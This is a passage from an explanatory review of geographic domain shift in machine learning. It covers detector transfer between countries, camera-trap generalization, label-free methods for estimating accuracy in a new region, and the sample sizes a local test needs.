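Kalluri and colleagues tried eight such methods in both directions on both benchmarks. Every one of them scored below the network with no adaptation at all. They express the benefit as a share of what local labels would have achieved:

relative gain = (adapted − unadapted) / (locally trained − unadapted)

For American networks on Asian scenes, the best method scored 34.7%, a relative gain of −12%. The adversarial method described above scored 29.6%, a relative gain of −50%. The same methods had produced large positive gains on DomainNet, a benchmark where the shift is mainly in visual style.

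Differences in class frequency are a likely reason. If, for example, baseball stadiums make up 10% of the American photographs and 1% of the Asian ones, the network can match the two sets of features only by giving stadium-like features to another 9% of the Asian images, which show something else. Kalluri and colleagues put more weight on differences in backgrounds and design, which these methods were not built to handle, but they did not test the explanations against each other.

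Regions also differ in which kinds of objects they contain. Kalluri and colleagues built a third benchmark in which the two regions share 62 classes and each has another 138 of its own. The best method designed for this situation reached 38.5% accuracy on the shared classes, compared with 70.7% for a network trained on Asian labels. Unlabeled images were a poor substitute for local labels in all these tests, although newer methods may do better.

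### German cars and American cars

An automated car has to locate other vehicles in three dimensions, and small errors in estimating their size matter a great deal. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained lidar detectors on five driving datasets and tested each detector on all five. The German dataset, KITTI, comes from around Karlsruhe in clear daytime weather. One of the American datasets, Waymo's, comes from Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View.

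A detection counted as correct if the predicted box overlapped the true one with an IoU of at least 0.7. The researchers measured this both in three dimensions and in a flat view from above. A predicted box with exactly the right centre but 15% too small in length, width and height would pass from above, where its IoU is 0.85² ≈ 0.72, but fail in three dimensions, where its IoU is 0.85³ ≈ 0.61.

The table gives average precision on Waymo's data, for clearly visible cars within 30 metres:

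| Detector | From above | In 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Germany | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| Same detector, average size difference added to its boxes | 86.1 | 16.2 |
| Same detector, retrained on German data with resized cars | 84.6 | 53.3 |
| Same detector, fine-tuned on 10 labeled American scenes | 87.4 | 70.9 |
| Trained on Waymo's data | 90.1 | 85.3 |

The German detector's score of 11.9 on American cars came mostly from boxes of the wrong size, not from missed cars. When Wang and colleagues gave each car that the detector found in Waymo's data its true dimensions and left its position unchanged, the score rose to 77.1. They also relaxed the overlap threshold in the opposite transfer, with foreign detectors on German roads. Below an IoU of about 0.4, the foreign detectors did as well as the German one, which shows that they were finding the cars but drawing the boxes inaccurately.

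A lidar scan shows only the near sides of a car, so a detector has to infer the rest from the cars it was trained on. At the time, Germany's best-selling car was a compact about four metres long, while the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck more than five metres long.

The remedy in the table's third row requires only the average dimensions of cars in each country. Wang and colleagues added the difference between the averages to every labeled box in the German data, stretched the lidar points inside each box to match, and continued training on the altered scenes. This closed 41 points of the 73-point gap between the German detector and the local one. Enlarging the trained detector's predicted boxes was much less reliable. It barely improved three-dimensional detection on Waymo's data and lowered the score on another American dataset from 27.7 to 9.0. The detector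 already draws somewhat larger boxes around larger cars, so adding the full difference makes them too large.

The average sizes used in this experiment came from the target datasets themselves, whereas a developer would have to rely on sales or registration figures. The lidar sensors also differed between datasets, and the local detector had about three times as many training scenes, so place does not explain all of the remaining loss. Ten labeled scenes recovered more of the loss than the size correction did, and they also correct for differences that nobody has identified.

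The same experiments show that a transfer gap near zero can hide a large loss. A detector trained on nuScenes, whose sparse lidar makes distant cars hard to detect, scored 38.1 in three dimensions on its own data and 38.2 on data that the company Lyft had collected in Palo Alto. A detector trained on the Palo Alto data scored 87.3 there, 49 points higher. The transfer gap did not reveal this difference because the nuScenes detector already scored low on its own data.

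### Minibuses, motorcycles and three minutes in Almaty

Camera-based models often have difficulty classifying objects in new places. *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (Nair, Tseng et al., 2024) tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries, on street photographs from six continents. The models had to outline and classify each road user. The score for each class was the average IoU between true and predicted outlines, with zero for any object that a model missed or misclassified.

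To isolate errors of naming, the researchers scored the same predictions again after merging classes that look alike. Cars, buses and trucks became one class, motorcycles and bicycles another, and pedestrians and riders a third. These are the results for one of the stronger models:

| Class | Europe, original | Africa, original | Europe, merged | Africa, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
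| Bus | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Truck | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Motorcycle | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Rider | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The model outlined African buses almost as well as European ones but usually classified them as cars. Many of the African buses are minibuses, which resemble the large cars and vans on European streets. The error is partly concept shift, since annotators in Europe would probably have labeled a similar vehicle as a car. The model also classified motorcycles with thin wheels as bicycles.

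Nair and colleagues conclude that classification is the main source of the geographic differences. The evidence is strong for buses, where merging reduced the variation between continents by 90%. For the other affected classes the reduction was between 11% and 47%, and more than half of the difference between Europe and Africa remained for trucks, motorcycles and riders. The model must have outlined some of those objects badly or missed them. The scoring also ignores false alarms, and the African results rest on only 154 photographs containing 80 buses. One older detector, Faster R-CNN, did slightly better on African buses than on European ones before any merging.

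Coarser classes are still a sensible option for someone who has to use a European model elsewhere and mainly needs to know where the vehicles are. They are less suitable if the car behaves differently around a bus, for example because passengers may step out from behind it.

Models trained for very coarse tasks can work in a new region with hardly any loss of accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained a model on street images from New York to identify which of nine categories, such as buses or traffic lights, appeared anywhere in an image. Its accuracy was 87.9% on other New York images and 86.9% on images from California. They suggest that tasks such as detection, which require the model to locate objects, would be a harder test.

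A test in Kazakhstan shows that a local score can be hard to interpret without a comparison. *Domain Generalization in Autonomous Driving* (Alimov and Meiramkhanov, 2024) tested three ready-made detectors on dashcam footage from Almaty. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, RT-DETR reached an F1 of 0.67, YOLO-NAS 0.53 and YOLOv8s 0.46. At 0.75, the scores fell to between 0.33 and 0.53, so imprecise boxes account for part of the error here too.

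The study reports no score for the same detectors on comparable footage from a familiar region, so readers cannot calculate a transfer gap from it. The sample is also very small, at 1,844 annotated frames, or about three minutes of driving at ten frames per second. The results cover five sequences, but the figures for two are identical to those for two others. RT-DETR scored 0.90 on one sequence and about 0.52 on those that did not repeat that score. Conditions within one city evidently mattered a great deal, and an average over so few scenes depends mostly on which ones the researchers filmed. The test may still help a local developer choose among the three detectors, since RT-DETR did best in every sequence.

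### Wildlife cameras

Geographic domain shift can also occur within a single country. Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm moves in front of them. Each camera photographs the same background thousands of times, and a model can learn to associate that background with the animals that pass there.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) set out the standard way to measure how much accuracy falls at new locations. The researchers trained on images taken on even-numbered days at ten of 20 camera locations. They tested on images from odd-numbered days at those ten locations and on images from nine others, so the location changed but the season stayed much the same. According to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), the 2018 work showed that tests at familiar cameras substantially overstate accuracy at new ones. The 2026 paper also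 cites a study of Parks Canada images in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at others. That loss was larger than most of those between continents, although all the cameras belonged to one national park service.

iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset in Koh and colleagues' collection, has 203,029 images from 323 cameras and treats every camera as a domain of its own. Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to training and testing at random. The new cameras therefore come from the same mixture of regions as the old ones, although the dataset's description does not say how far apart they are. The researchers measured the loss on two separate groups of new cameras, one for tuning and one for the final test. Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

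| Images | Accuracy, familiar cameras | Accuracy, new cameras | Macro F1, familiar cameras | Macro F1, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning (32 new cameras) | 82.5 | 62.7 | 48.8 | 37.4 |
| Final test (48 new cameras) | 75.7 | 71.6 | 47.0 | 31.0 |

In the final test, accuracy fell by four points while macro F1 fell by 16. About a third of all images contain no animal, and a model can label those correctly at a new camera without recognising any species there. Accuracy is the wrong measure for rare animals, which are often the ones ecologists care about most. In the tuning images, accuracy fell by 20 points. Koh and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the share of empty images, which was smaller among the tuning cameras. The estimated loss of accuracy could therefore be four points or 20, depending on which cameras are drawn at random from the same collection.

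Newer models still have this problem. *WildIng* (2026) reports that camera-trap methods built on foundation models perform well at familiar locations but often perform poorly at others, and proposes adding text to the image features to make them less dependent on location. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) describes how seasons, changes in habitat and migration degrade a model's performance even at a fixed site.

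*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) evaluates models on public datasets that were not used to train the model it introduces. To calculate a margin of error, the researchers resample the test data 1,000 times and recompute the score each time. They resample whole camera sites where they can, because pictures from the same camera are not independent.

### How to locate the fault in a local test

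An average over all objects can make a serious failure look minor. The African street images in Nair and colleagues' test contain 1,090 cars, 84 trucks and 80 buses. The model's average score across all these vehicles is 0.65. It would be 0.71 if the model scored as well on each vehicle type as it did in Europe. That difference of 0.06 obscures a fall of 0.26 in the score for buses, which would matter to a regulator deciding whether to admit automated vehicles to a new city.

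Someone who has labeled a local test set can find out more from it at almost no extra cost by scoring the same predictions in several ways:

| Change to the scoring | What a large rise in the score suggests |
|---|---|
| Lower the overlap threshold | The system finds objects but draws them badly |
| Give detected objects their true sizes, keeping their positions | It has learned the source region's typical sizes |
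| Merge classes that look alike | It finds objects but gives them the wrong names |

For the relief organisation, the first check may be the most useful. Suppose the building detector's F1 in country B is 0.40 at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.75 at a threshold of 0.2. The detector is then finding most of the houses, and the organisation could already use it to estimate how many there are, but would have to correct the outlines before measuring floor area. If the score stays near 0.40 at both thresholds, the detector is missing houses or reporting ones that do not exist, and correcting the outlines will not help.

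The organisation should also score each district and type of building separately, but estimates from small groups are imprecise. If a detector finds half of 80 buildings, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 39% to 61%, and clustering would widen it. So the organisation has to decide before labeling which groups matter most, and collect enough examples of each.

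## Predicting accuracy in a new place without labels

The relief organisation can get satellite images of country B and run the building detector on them for little more than the cost of the computing, but someone has to draw the correct outlines. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues start from this imbalance in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), noting that target images are comparatively abundant while new labels take a lot of time and money, especially if conditions in the target keep changing. An estimate of accuracy that needed only images would also let the organisation check every district of country B, not just the few it can afford to label.

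Methods for this differ in what they require and what they produce:

| Method | What the tester needs from the source | What the tester needs from the target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The model | Images | Estimated accuracy |
| Thresholded confidence | The model and labeled test images | Images | Estimated accuracy |
| Agreement between models | Several models and labeled test images | Images | Estimated accuracy of each model |
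| GEOSPOT | Images, coordinates or both | Images, coordinates or both | A distance between two regions |
| Area of applicability | The input variables of the training data | The same variables | "Inside" or "outside" for each location |
| Suitability filter | The model and two sets of labeled images | Images | "Suitable" or "inconclusive" |

Researchers developed confidence-based methods mainly for classifiers, which give each image one label. These methods are harder to apply to a detector because it gives confidence scores only for the buildings it reports, so the scores provide no direct information about the buildings it missed. The examples below therefore use a simpler version of the detector that classifies each image tile by whether it contains a building.

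### Confidence and the Air Force test

A classifier computes a score *z* for each class and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / sum over all classes j of exp(z_j)

The largest of these probabilities is the model's confidence. With three classes and scores of 4, 1 and 0, the confidence is about 94%. The formula only compares the classes with each other, so an image unlike anything in the training data can still produce a very high confidence.

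A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. If the tile classifier were well calibrated in country B, its average confidence there would be a good estimate of its accuracy. Developers can calibrate a model on source data, but Garg and colleagues point out that such models are seldom calibrated on a new domain.

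In 2021 Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described a test in which an experimental target recognition program was badly overconfident. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%.

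The 90% was the program's confidence, not its measured accuracy, so the figures do not show accuracy falling from 90% to 25%. Simpson said that the program had worked well under the original conditions but gave no score for them. The test does not measure geographic domain shift, because the sensor and the viewing angle both changed and nothing in Simpson's account suggests that the location mattered. The account is also weak evidence of how often such failures occur, because it covers one program and omits the number of images. But it does show the risk of taking confidence at face value, since average confidence would have overestimated the program's accuracy by 65 percentage points.

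### Thresholds fitted on source data

Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), does not take confidence at face value. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model on labeled source images that it did not train on, and measure its accuracy. Suppose this is 80%.
2. Find the confidence that 80% of those images exceed, say 0.72.
3. Run the model on unlabeled target images and count how many exceed 0.72. If 65% do, the estimated accuracy in the target region is 65%.

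A model that is overconfident everywhere causes no problem, because the threshold is then higher too. ATC fails if the model makes new kinds of mistakes with high confidence. If the Air Force program's scores were as high with the second sensor as with the first, ATC would have predicted no loss of accuracy.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared such methods on 18 test sets in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. One was FMoW, the satellite image collection behind the land use benchmark discussed earlier. The table gives the average difference between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points.

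| Method | Satellite land use (FMoW) | Average of 18 test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 4.0 | 12.3 |
| ATC, using the highest class probability | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| ATC, using the spread of all class probabilities | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| COTT | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 2.7 | 7.3 |

COTT compares the mix of classes the model predicts in the target with the true mix in the source. It was among the best methods on average but among the worst on satellite images, so average performance is a poor guide to choosing a method for a particular task.

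FRAP, which Li and colleagues developed, also uses predictions from a general vision model such as CLIP or SigLIP. The general model classifies the target images using the names of the classes. FRAP rescales this model's confidence to match the original model's, then merges the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident. It then measures how well the original model's predictions agree with the merged ones and applies a threshold fitted on source data, much as ATC does. When Li and colleagues replaced the general model with random predictions, the average error rose only from 6.5 to 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC. Much of FRAP's performance therefore seems to come from the threshold. The general model can help only where it recognises things that the original model gets wrong.

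An error of two or three points on satellite images would be small enough for many decisions. But FMoW's training data cover every world region, and accuracy could well be harder to estimate in a country with no training images.

Tests on new camera locations were less encouraging. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied ten label-free methods to 1,444 models and 29 datasets. It measured how well each method ranked different models by accuracy on the same target data, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation. ATC reached 0.96 on the satellite benchmark but only 0.67 and 0.37 on the two camera-trap datasets, where no method exceeded 0.7. The methods did best on artificially corrupted images, which had also been the most common test material in earlier studies.

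Yu and colleagues suspect that misleading cues cause some of the failures. In one dataset of faces, most blond people in the training images are women, and models tend to confidently classify blond men as not blond. When the researchers grouped images in a way that involved no such cue, the failures disappeared. The background at a wildlife camera could mislead a model in the same way, though the researchers did not test this.

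### Accuracy on the line

Label-free estimates can also come from comparing many models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained a range of models on the same source data, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on target data against its accuracy on source data. For many datasets the points lay close to a line of the form

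Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. For 162 models on the satellite benchmark, *R*² was 0.984. The target score was accuracy in the worst region, which was not new to the models.

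A simplified case explains how such a line can arise. Suppose the data from two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). Suppose also that in the target region μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula for accuracy gives

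Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + βθ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier lies near the same line. If α/γ is 0.7, a source accuracy of 90% corresponds to a target accuracy of 82%, and 80% corresponds to 72%. The classifiers no longer lie near one line if the shift affects a feature that some models rely on much more than others, because the last term then differs from model to model.

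Miller and colleagues found such exceptions in real data. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue slides from the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new hospital. On wildlife camera images, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, whose line fit loosely (*R*² = 0.54).

Drawing the line requires target labels because each point on the plot includes a target accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement follows one with the same slope and intercept. A tester can therefore fit *a* and *b* to the agreement rates and use them to predict target accuracy from source accuracy. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is −0.3, a model with 80% accuracy in the source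 should have about 68% in the target.

Testers get a partial warning when the method fails. On the hospital and wildlife datasets, where accuracy did not follow a line, agreement did not either. A tester who sees widely scattered agreement rates should discard the estimate.

Models with higher source accuracy can even have lower target accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) altered the satellite data so that region and land use were correlated in the training set, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. They trained more than 400 models. Among those that had memorised the training set, including its wrong labels, models with higher source accuracy tended to do worse on the original test set. A buyer who chose the model with the highest source accuracy would have got one of the least accurate on the target.

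The relation became positive again when the labels were clean, and was positive but weaker when the models had not fully memorised the noisy labels. Few real datasets have labels as bad as these, so the experiment shows that the line can reverse but not that it often does. A buyer can reduce the risk by asking how the developers checked their labels and whether some land uses appear mainly in one region of the training data.

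### Distances between regions

If several countries are candidates for the detector, the organisation might first want to know which most resembles country A. *OT on the Map* proposes a measure called GEOSPOT, based on optimal transport, which treats the data from each region as a pile of small weights and finds the way to rearrange one pile into the other with the least total change. Suppose half the tiles in country A show villages and half show towns, while 80% in country B show villages. If changing a town tile to a village tile counts as 1 and leaving a tile unchanged counts as 0, the least total change comes from converting 30% of the tiles, and the distance is 0.3.

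GEOSPOT calculates the cost for each pair of data points from two differences. In its simplest form,

cost = λ × difference in image features + (1 − λ) × difference in location

The features come from a pretrained network. For location, the researchers tried distance over the ground and the output of GeoCLIP, a network that turns coordinates into a numerical description of a place. GeoCLIP learned these descriptions by matching coordinates to geotagged Flickr photographs. A tester who sets λ to zero needs only coordinates, and can therefore compare two countries before collecting any images.

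To check the measure, the researchers trained one model in the source country and one in the target country, and tested both in the target. They defined the difficulty of the transfer as

(accuracy of source model − accuracy of target model) / accuracy of target model

This formula leaves out how hard the target country is for any model. The table shows the absolute rank correlation between the distance and the difficulty across pairs of countries.

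| Distance calculated from | Satellite land use, 25 countries | Flickr photographs, 62 countries | Everyday objects, 19 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| GeoCLIP descriptions of location | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Distance over the ground | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Distance over the ground was the weakest predictor on all three datasets, so the organisation should not assume that a detector will work in a country just because it is nearby. GeoCLIP distance did much better on satellite images, but its *R*² was still only 0.41, which left more than half of the variation in difficulty unexplained. That is enough to separate promising countries from unpromising ones, but not to predict whether accuracy will fall by 12 points or 20. For everyday objects, GeoCLIP distance is a poor predictor of difficulty.

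Transfer between two places often works better in one direction than the other, but a distance is also the same both ways. In Moubane's comparison of building datasets, transfer worked much better from Christchurch to Texas than from Texas to Christchurch. If that surprising result holds up, no single distance could predict both outcomes.

The measure can also help developers choose training data. With a limit of 2,000 photographs, the researchers picked the source countries that together had the smallest distance to a target country. This gave better accuracy for China, Brazil and the United States than picking countries at random. The countries chosen for Brazil included its neighbours Argentina and Colombia, but also France and Portugal.

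### The area of applicability

A region-wide distance can hide large differences within a country. Environmental scientists often want a separate answer for each location on a map, and *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) describes a method for this. It compares locations by the variables the model uses, such as rainfall, elevation and satellite measurements. For each location, the software finds the most similar training point and divides the difference between the two by the average difference between training points. The result is a dissimilarity index, which is zero for a location identical to a training point in those variables.

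The software then needs a cutoff. According to *waywiser* (2023), a software package that implements the method, this is

cutoff = 75th percentile + 1.5 × (75th percentile − 25th percentile)

with both percentiles taken from the index values of the training data. If they are 0.10 and 0.20, the cutoff is 0.35. A hillside with an index of 0.30 is inside the area of applicability, and a desert with an index of 0.90 is outside it. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes the area as the part of the map where the developers assume that the model's cross-validated performance holds.

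The method therefore depends on how the data are split for cross-validation, and an unsuitable split makes the resulting map unreliable. Meyer and Pebesma give the example of 500 training points clustered around 50 locations. Random and spatial cross-validation produce different areas of applicability, each with its own error estimate, and they consider random cross-validation inappropriate for such data.

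The method suits models with a few dozen input variables. A colour image 300 metres on a side, at 50 centimetres per pixel, contains more than a million values, and two images of the same village on different days could differ in nearly all of them. A developer would have to compare the network's internal features instead of pixel values. But a network trained in country A may produce similar features for a thatched hut and a haystack, so the hut would appear familiar even though the network cannot recognise it.

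### The suitability filter

A user often needs a decision more than an estimate. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, ask whether accuracy on the user's unlabeled data is lower than on the developer's test data by more than a margin *m*, which the user chooses. The filter works as follows:

1. For each image, compute 12 signals from the model's output, such as its highest class probability and the gap between its two highest scores.
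2. On labeled source images set aside for this purpose, fit a logistic regression that uses the signals to predict the probability that the model is right.
3. Apply the regression to the source test images and to the target images, and average the probabilities in each set.
4. Test statistically whether the target average is less than *m* below the source average.

The test statistic is

t = (target average + m − source average) / √(s_target² / n_target + s_source² / n_source)

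where *s* is the standard deviation of the probabilities and *n* the number of images. Suppose the averages are 0.80 in country A and 0.79 in country B, with 1,000 images from each and standard deviations of 0.25. With a margin of 0.05, *t* is about 3.6. That is well above the 1.65 needed at the 5% significance level, so the filter returns "suitable". Below that value it returns "inconclusive", which can mean either that the model is worse in country B or that there were too few images to tell.

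Pouget and colleagues ran almost 29,000 experiments on the satellite benchmark with a margin of zero. Whenever accuracy on the user data was more than three points below the test accuracy, the filter correctly withheld approval. When accuracy on the user data was more than three points above, the filter gave approval over 80% of the time. Most of its mistakes occurred when the two accuracies were close, which is when mistakes matter least.

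These are good results, but the number of experiments makes them look stronger than they are. The researchers combined three trained models with 46 groups of images and many ways of dividing the source data, so most experiments reuse the same images. Some of the drops in accuracy were also very large. On African images from 2016 and 2017, accuracy was only 33.5%, compared with 56% to 60% in the other regions.

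The choice of signals matters too. Using all 12, the filter wrongly approved about 2% of the unsuitable cases among images from later years, compared with 81% when it used only the standard deviation of the raw class scores.

The logistic regression often overestimated accuracy on the user data because it had learned to recognize correct predictions from source images. The overestimate tended to grow as performance fell, but more slowly than the actual loss, so the filter still caught the large drops. A margin above zero leaves less room for such errors. If the true accuracy in country B is 0.70 in the example above, the detector has lost ten points of accuracy, yet the filter has approved it with a margin of five.

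Pouget and colleagues suggest correcting the margin with a small labeled sample from the user:

corrected m = m + (overestimate on source data) − (overestimate on target data)

An overestimate of 0.09 in country B and none in country A gives a corrected margin of −0.04, so the filter no longer approves the model. The correction is useful for later checks on new images from country B, but the guarantee on false approvals then depends on labels. Pouget and colleagues also limit the method to covariate shift and advise against relying on it where any single error could be dangerous.

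### Why every method needs an assumption

All of these methods can fail completely under concept shift, where the right answer for the same image changes from one place to another. Suppose a model labels every settlement with sheet-metal roofs "informal", and the images from two countries are identical:

| Country | Settlements with metal roofs | Actually informal | Model's confidence | Model's accuracy |
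|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 95% |
| B | 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 5% |

Every label-free method gives the same result for both rows. The confidence scores are the same, any set of models agrees equally often, and the distance between the images is zero. Each location in country B has a perfect match in the training data, so it lies inside the area of applicability. With enough images and a positive margin, the model passes the suitability filter.

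Garg and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on the classifier, the source data and the target images determine its target accuracy only if they also determine P(y | x), the probability of each label given a target image. Anyone who can estimate the accuracy of every possible classifier therefore knows enough to build the best one. As a result, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

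The problem can arise without concept shift, because covariate shift and label shift can produce the same images but different accuracies. Suppose half the fields in country A grow wheat and half grow barley. From above, 90% of the wheat fields and 40% of the barley fields look bright. A model that labels every bright field wheat and every other field barley is 75% accurate there. In country B, 85% of the fields look bright.

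If farmers in country B grow more wheat but each crop looks the same as in country A, wheat must cover 90% of the fields. The model's accuracy is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. But if a bright field is wheat as often as it was in country A, accuracy is 0.85 × 69% + 0.15 × 86%, or about 72%. The images are compatible with both figures. National crop statistics could show which is closer to the truth, since the first explanation requires 90% wheat and the second only about 61%. Even without labeled fields, a tester can sometimes use outside information like this instead of a blind assumption.

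### Ranking, refusing and directing labels

Label-free methods are most useful for decisions in which a mistake is easy to correct. If the relief organisation has to choose among ten districts for a pilot project, it can rank them by ATC or GEOSPOT and start labelling in the most promising ones. The ranking only has to be better than chance to save some work, and the organisation can use the labels to find errors in it.

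The methods can also give the organisation good reason not to use the detector in a district until someone has tested it there, for example if most of the district lies outside the area of applicability or ATC estimates an accuracy of 30%. Refusing can be a mistake, since a model may work well on images that differ from its training data. But a wrong refusal causes a delay or some extra labeling, whereas a wrong approval could leave villages off a relief map.

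A favourable estimate is weaker evidence than an unfavourable one, because a model that is confidently wrong also produces favourable estimates. The organisation should therefore treat a favourable estimate as a reason to test the detector in that district, not as a substitute for the test.

The organisation can assign more annotation time to districts where confidence is low, models disagree or the distance to the training data is large. It should still label a random sample of tiles from the districts that look safe, since concept shift would go unnoticed there. If it labels tiles from some groups more heavily than others, it has to weight the results by each group's share of country B to estimate overall accuracy for the country. The number of places and labels the local test set needs depends on how precise the accuracy estimate has to be.

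## How many places and how many labels a local test needs

A sample of images from country B can test whether a detector works there. Testing whether it will work in a new country requires a sample of countries, in which a million labels from one country count as a single observation.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, recommend a local study before anyone uses a medical risk model in a new place, and studies in many places to learn how much its performance varies. They regard a good result in one location as a snapshot of that location, its patients and the period of the study. Even good results from tens of locations would not guarantee that the model works in another.

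### Labels for one place

The relief organisation cannot label all of country B, so it has to draw a sample. In a probability sample, every image tile in the country has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The simplest way to draw one is to number all the tiles and pick some at random. Tiles chosen because they are free of cloud or close to a road are not a probability sample, and labeling more of them does not remove the bias.

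For a simple random sample, the number of labels needed to estimate an accuracy *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating an accuracy near 80% to within three points takes about 683 independent labels. A margin of five points takes 246 labels, and a margin of one point takes 6,147. The size of the country hardly affects these numbers as long as the sample is a small part of it.

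Lehmann and colleagues found similar margins in their tests of geospatial models, typically 0.7 points on a dataset with 5,400 test images and 3.0 points on one with 993. Among pairs of the ten best classification models on one dataset, the 95% intervals overlapped 73% of the time. A buyer who picks the top model from such a ranking may be choosing largely by chance.

Only labels that affect the score count toward the 683. Recall depends only on tiles that contain buildings, and in a desert where 0.5% of tiles do, a random sample of 683 would include about three or four. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class, which would mean labeling 20,000 to 40,000 random desert tiles.

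The organisation can save most of that work by sampling more heavily where it expects buildings, as long as it weights each result by the inverse of the tile's chance of selection. Suppose 10% of tiles lie in settled areas and 90% in open country. The organisation labels 300 of each, and the detector is right on 80% of the settled tiles and 97% of the others. The raw average is 88.5%, but the weighted estimate for the whole country is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 97% = 95.3%. However, each error in open country counts nine times as much as one in a settled area, so a few errors there can change the estimate a lot.

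Some users care less about average accuracy than about a rare and serious failure. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is about 5%, so 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The upper bound after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such trials. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and a test that allows one failure needs about 473 trials to reach 1%.

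### More sites or more images

These sample sizes assume independent labels. With *m* images per site and a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ from the example of the 20 towns, which statisticians call the design effect. With a correlation of 0.1, the same 1,000 images can carry very different amounts of information:

| Sites | Images per site | Design effect | Equivalent independent images |
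|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 20.9 | about 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 5.9 | about 170 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 | about 530 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

At an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about six points with 20 sites, compared with 2.5 points for 1,000 independent images. Labeling more images at the same 20 sites helps little, because they can never provide more information than 20/0.1 = 200 independent images.

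New sites cost more than extra images, because someone has to buy another satellite scene or learn what local houses look like. If adding a site costs *c* times as much as labeling one image, the most efficient number of images per site is

m = √(c × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

With *c* at 25 and ρ at 0.1, that is 15 images. Nobody knows ρ in advance, but a small pilot at several sites gives a rough value.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no errors. Three hundred error-free frames from one drive down one street are far from 300 independent trials. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that an automated vehicle's successive decisions may depend on each other, which makes independence an approximation at best.

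### A forecast for the next region

Now suppose the developers have tested the detector in ten regions that supplied no training data, with plenty of labels in each. Its accuracy averages 90%, and the standard deviation between regions is four points. The 95% confidence interval for the average is

90 ± 2.26 × 4 / √10, or about 87% to 93%

A buyer in an eleventh region needs a prediction interval instead, which is meant to contain the accuracy in one new region:

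90 ± 2.26 × 4 × √(1 + 1/10), or about 80% to 99%

The number 2.26 comes from the *t* distribution and allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from ten values. Testing 40 regions instead of ten, with the same average and spread, would narrow the first interval to about 89% to 91% but the second only to 82% to 98%. The remaining uncertainty comes from real variation between regions, which testing elsewhere cannot remove.

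With few labels per region, part of the observed spread is only sampling error. Medical statisticians allow for this with a formula that *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* sets out:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

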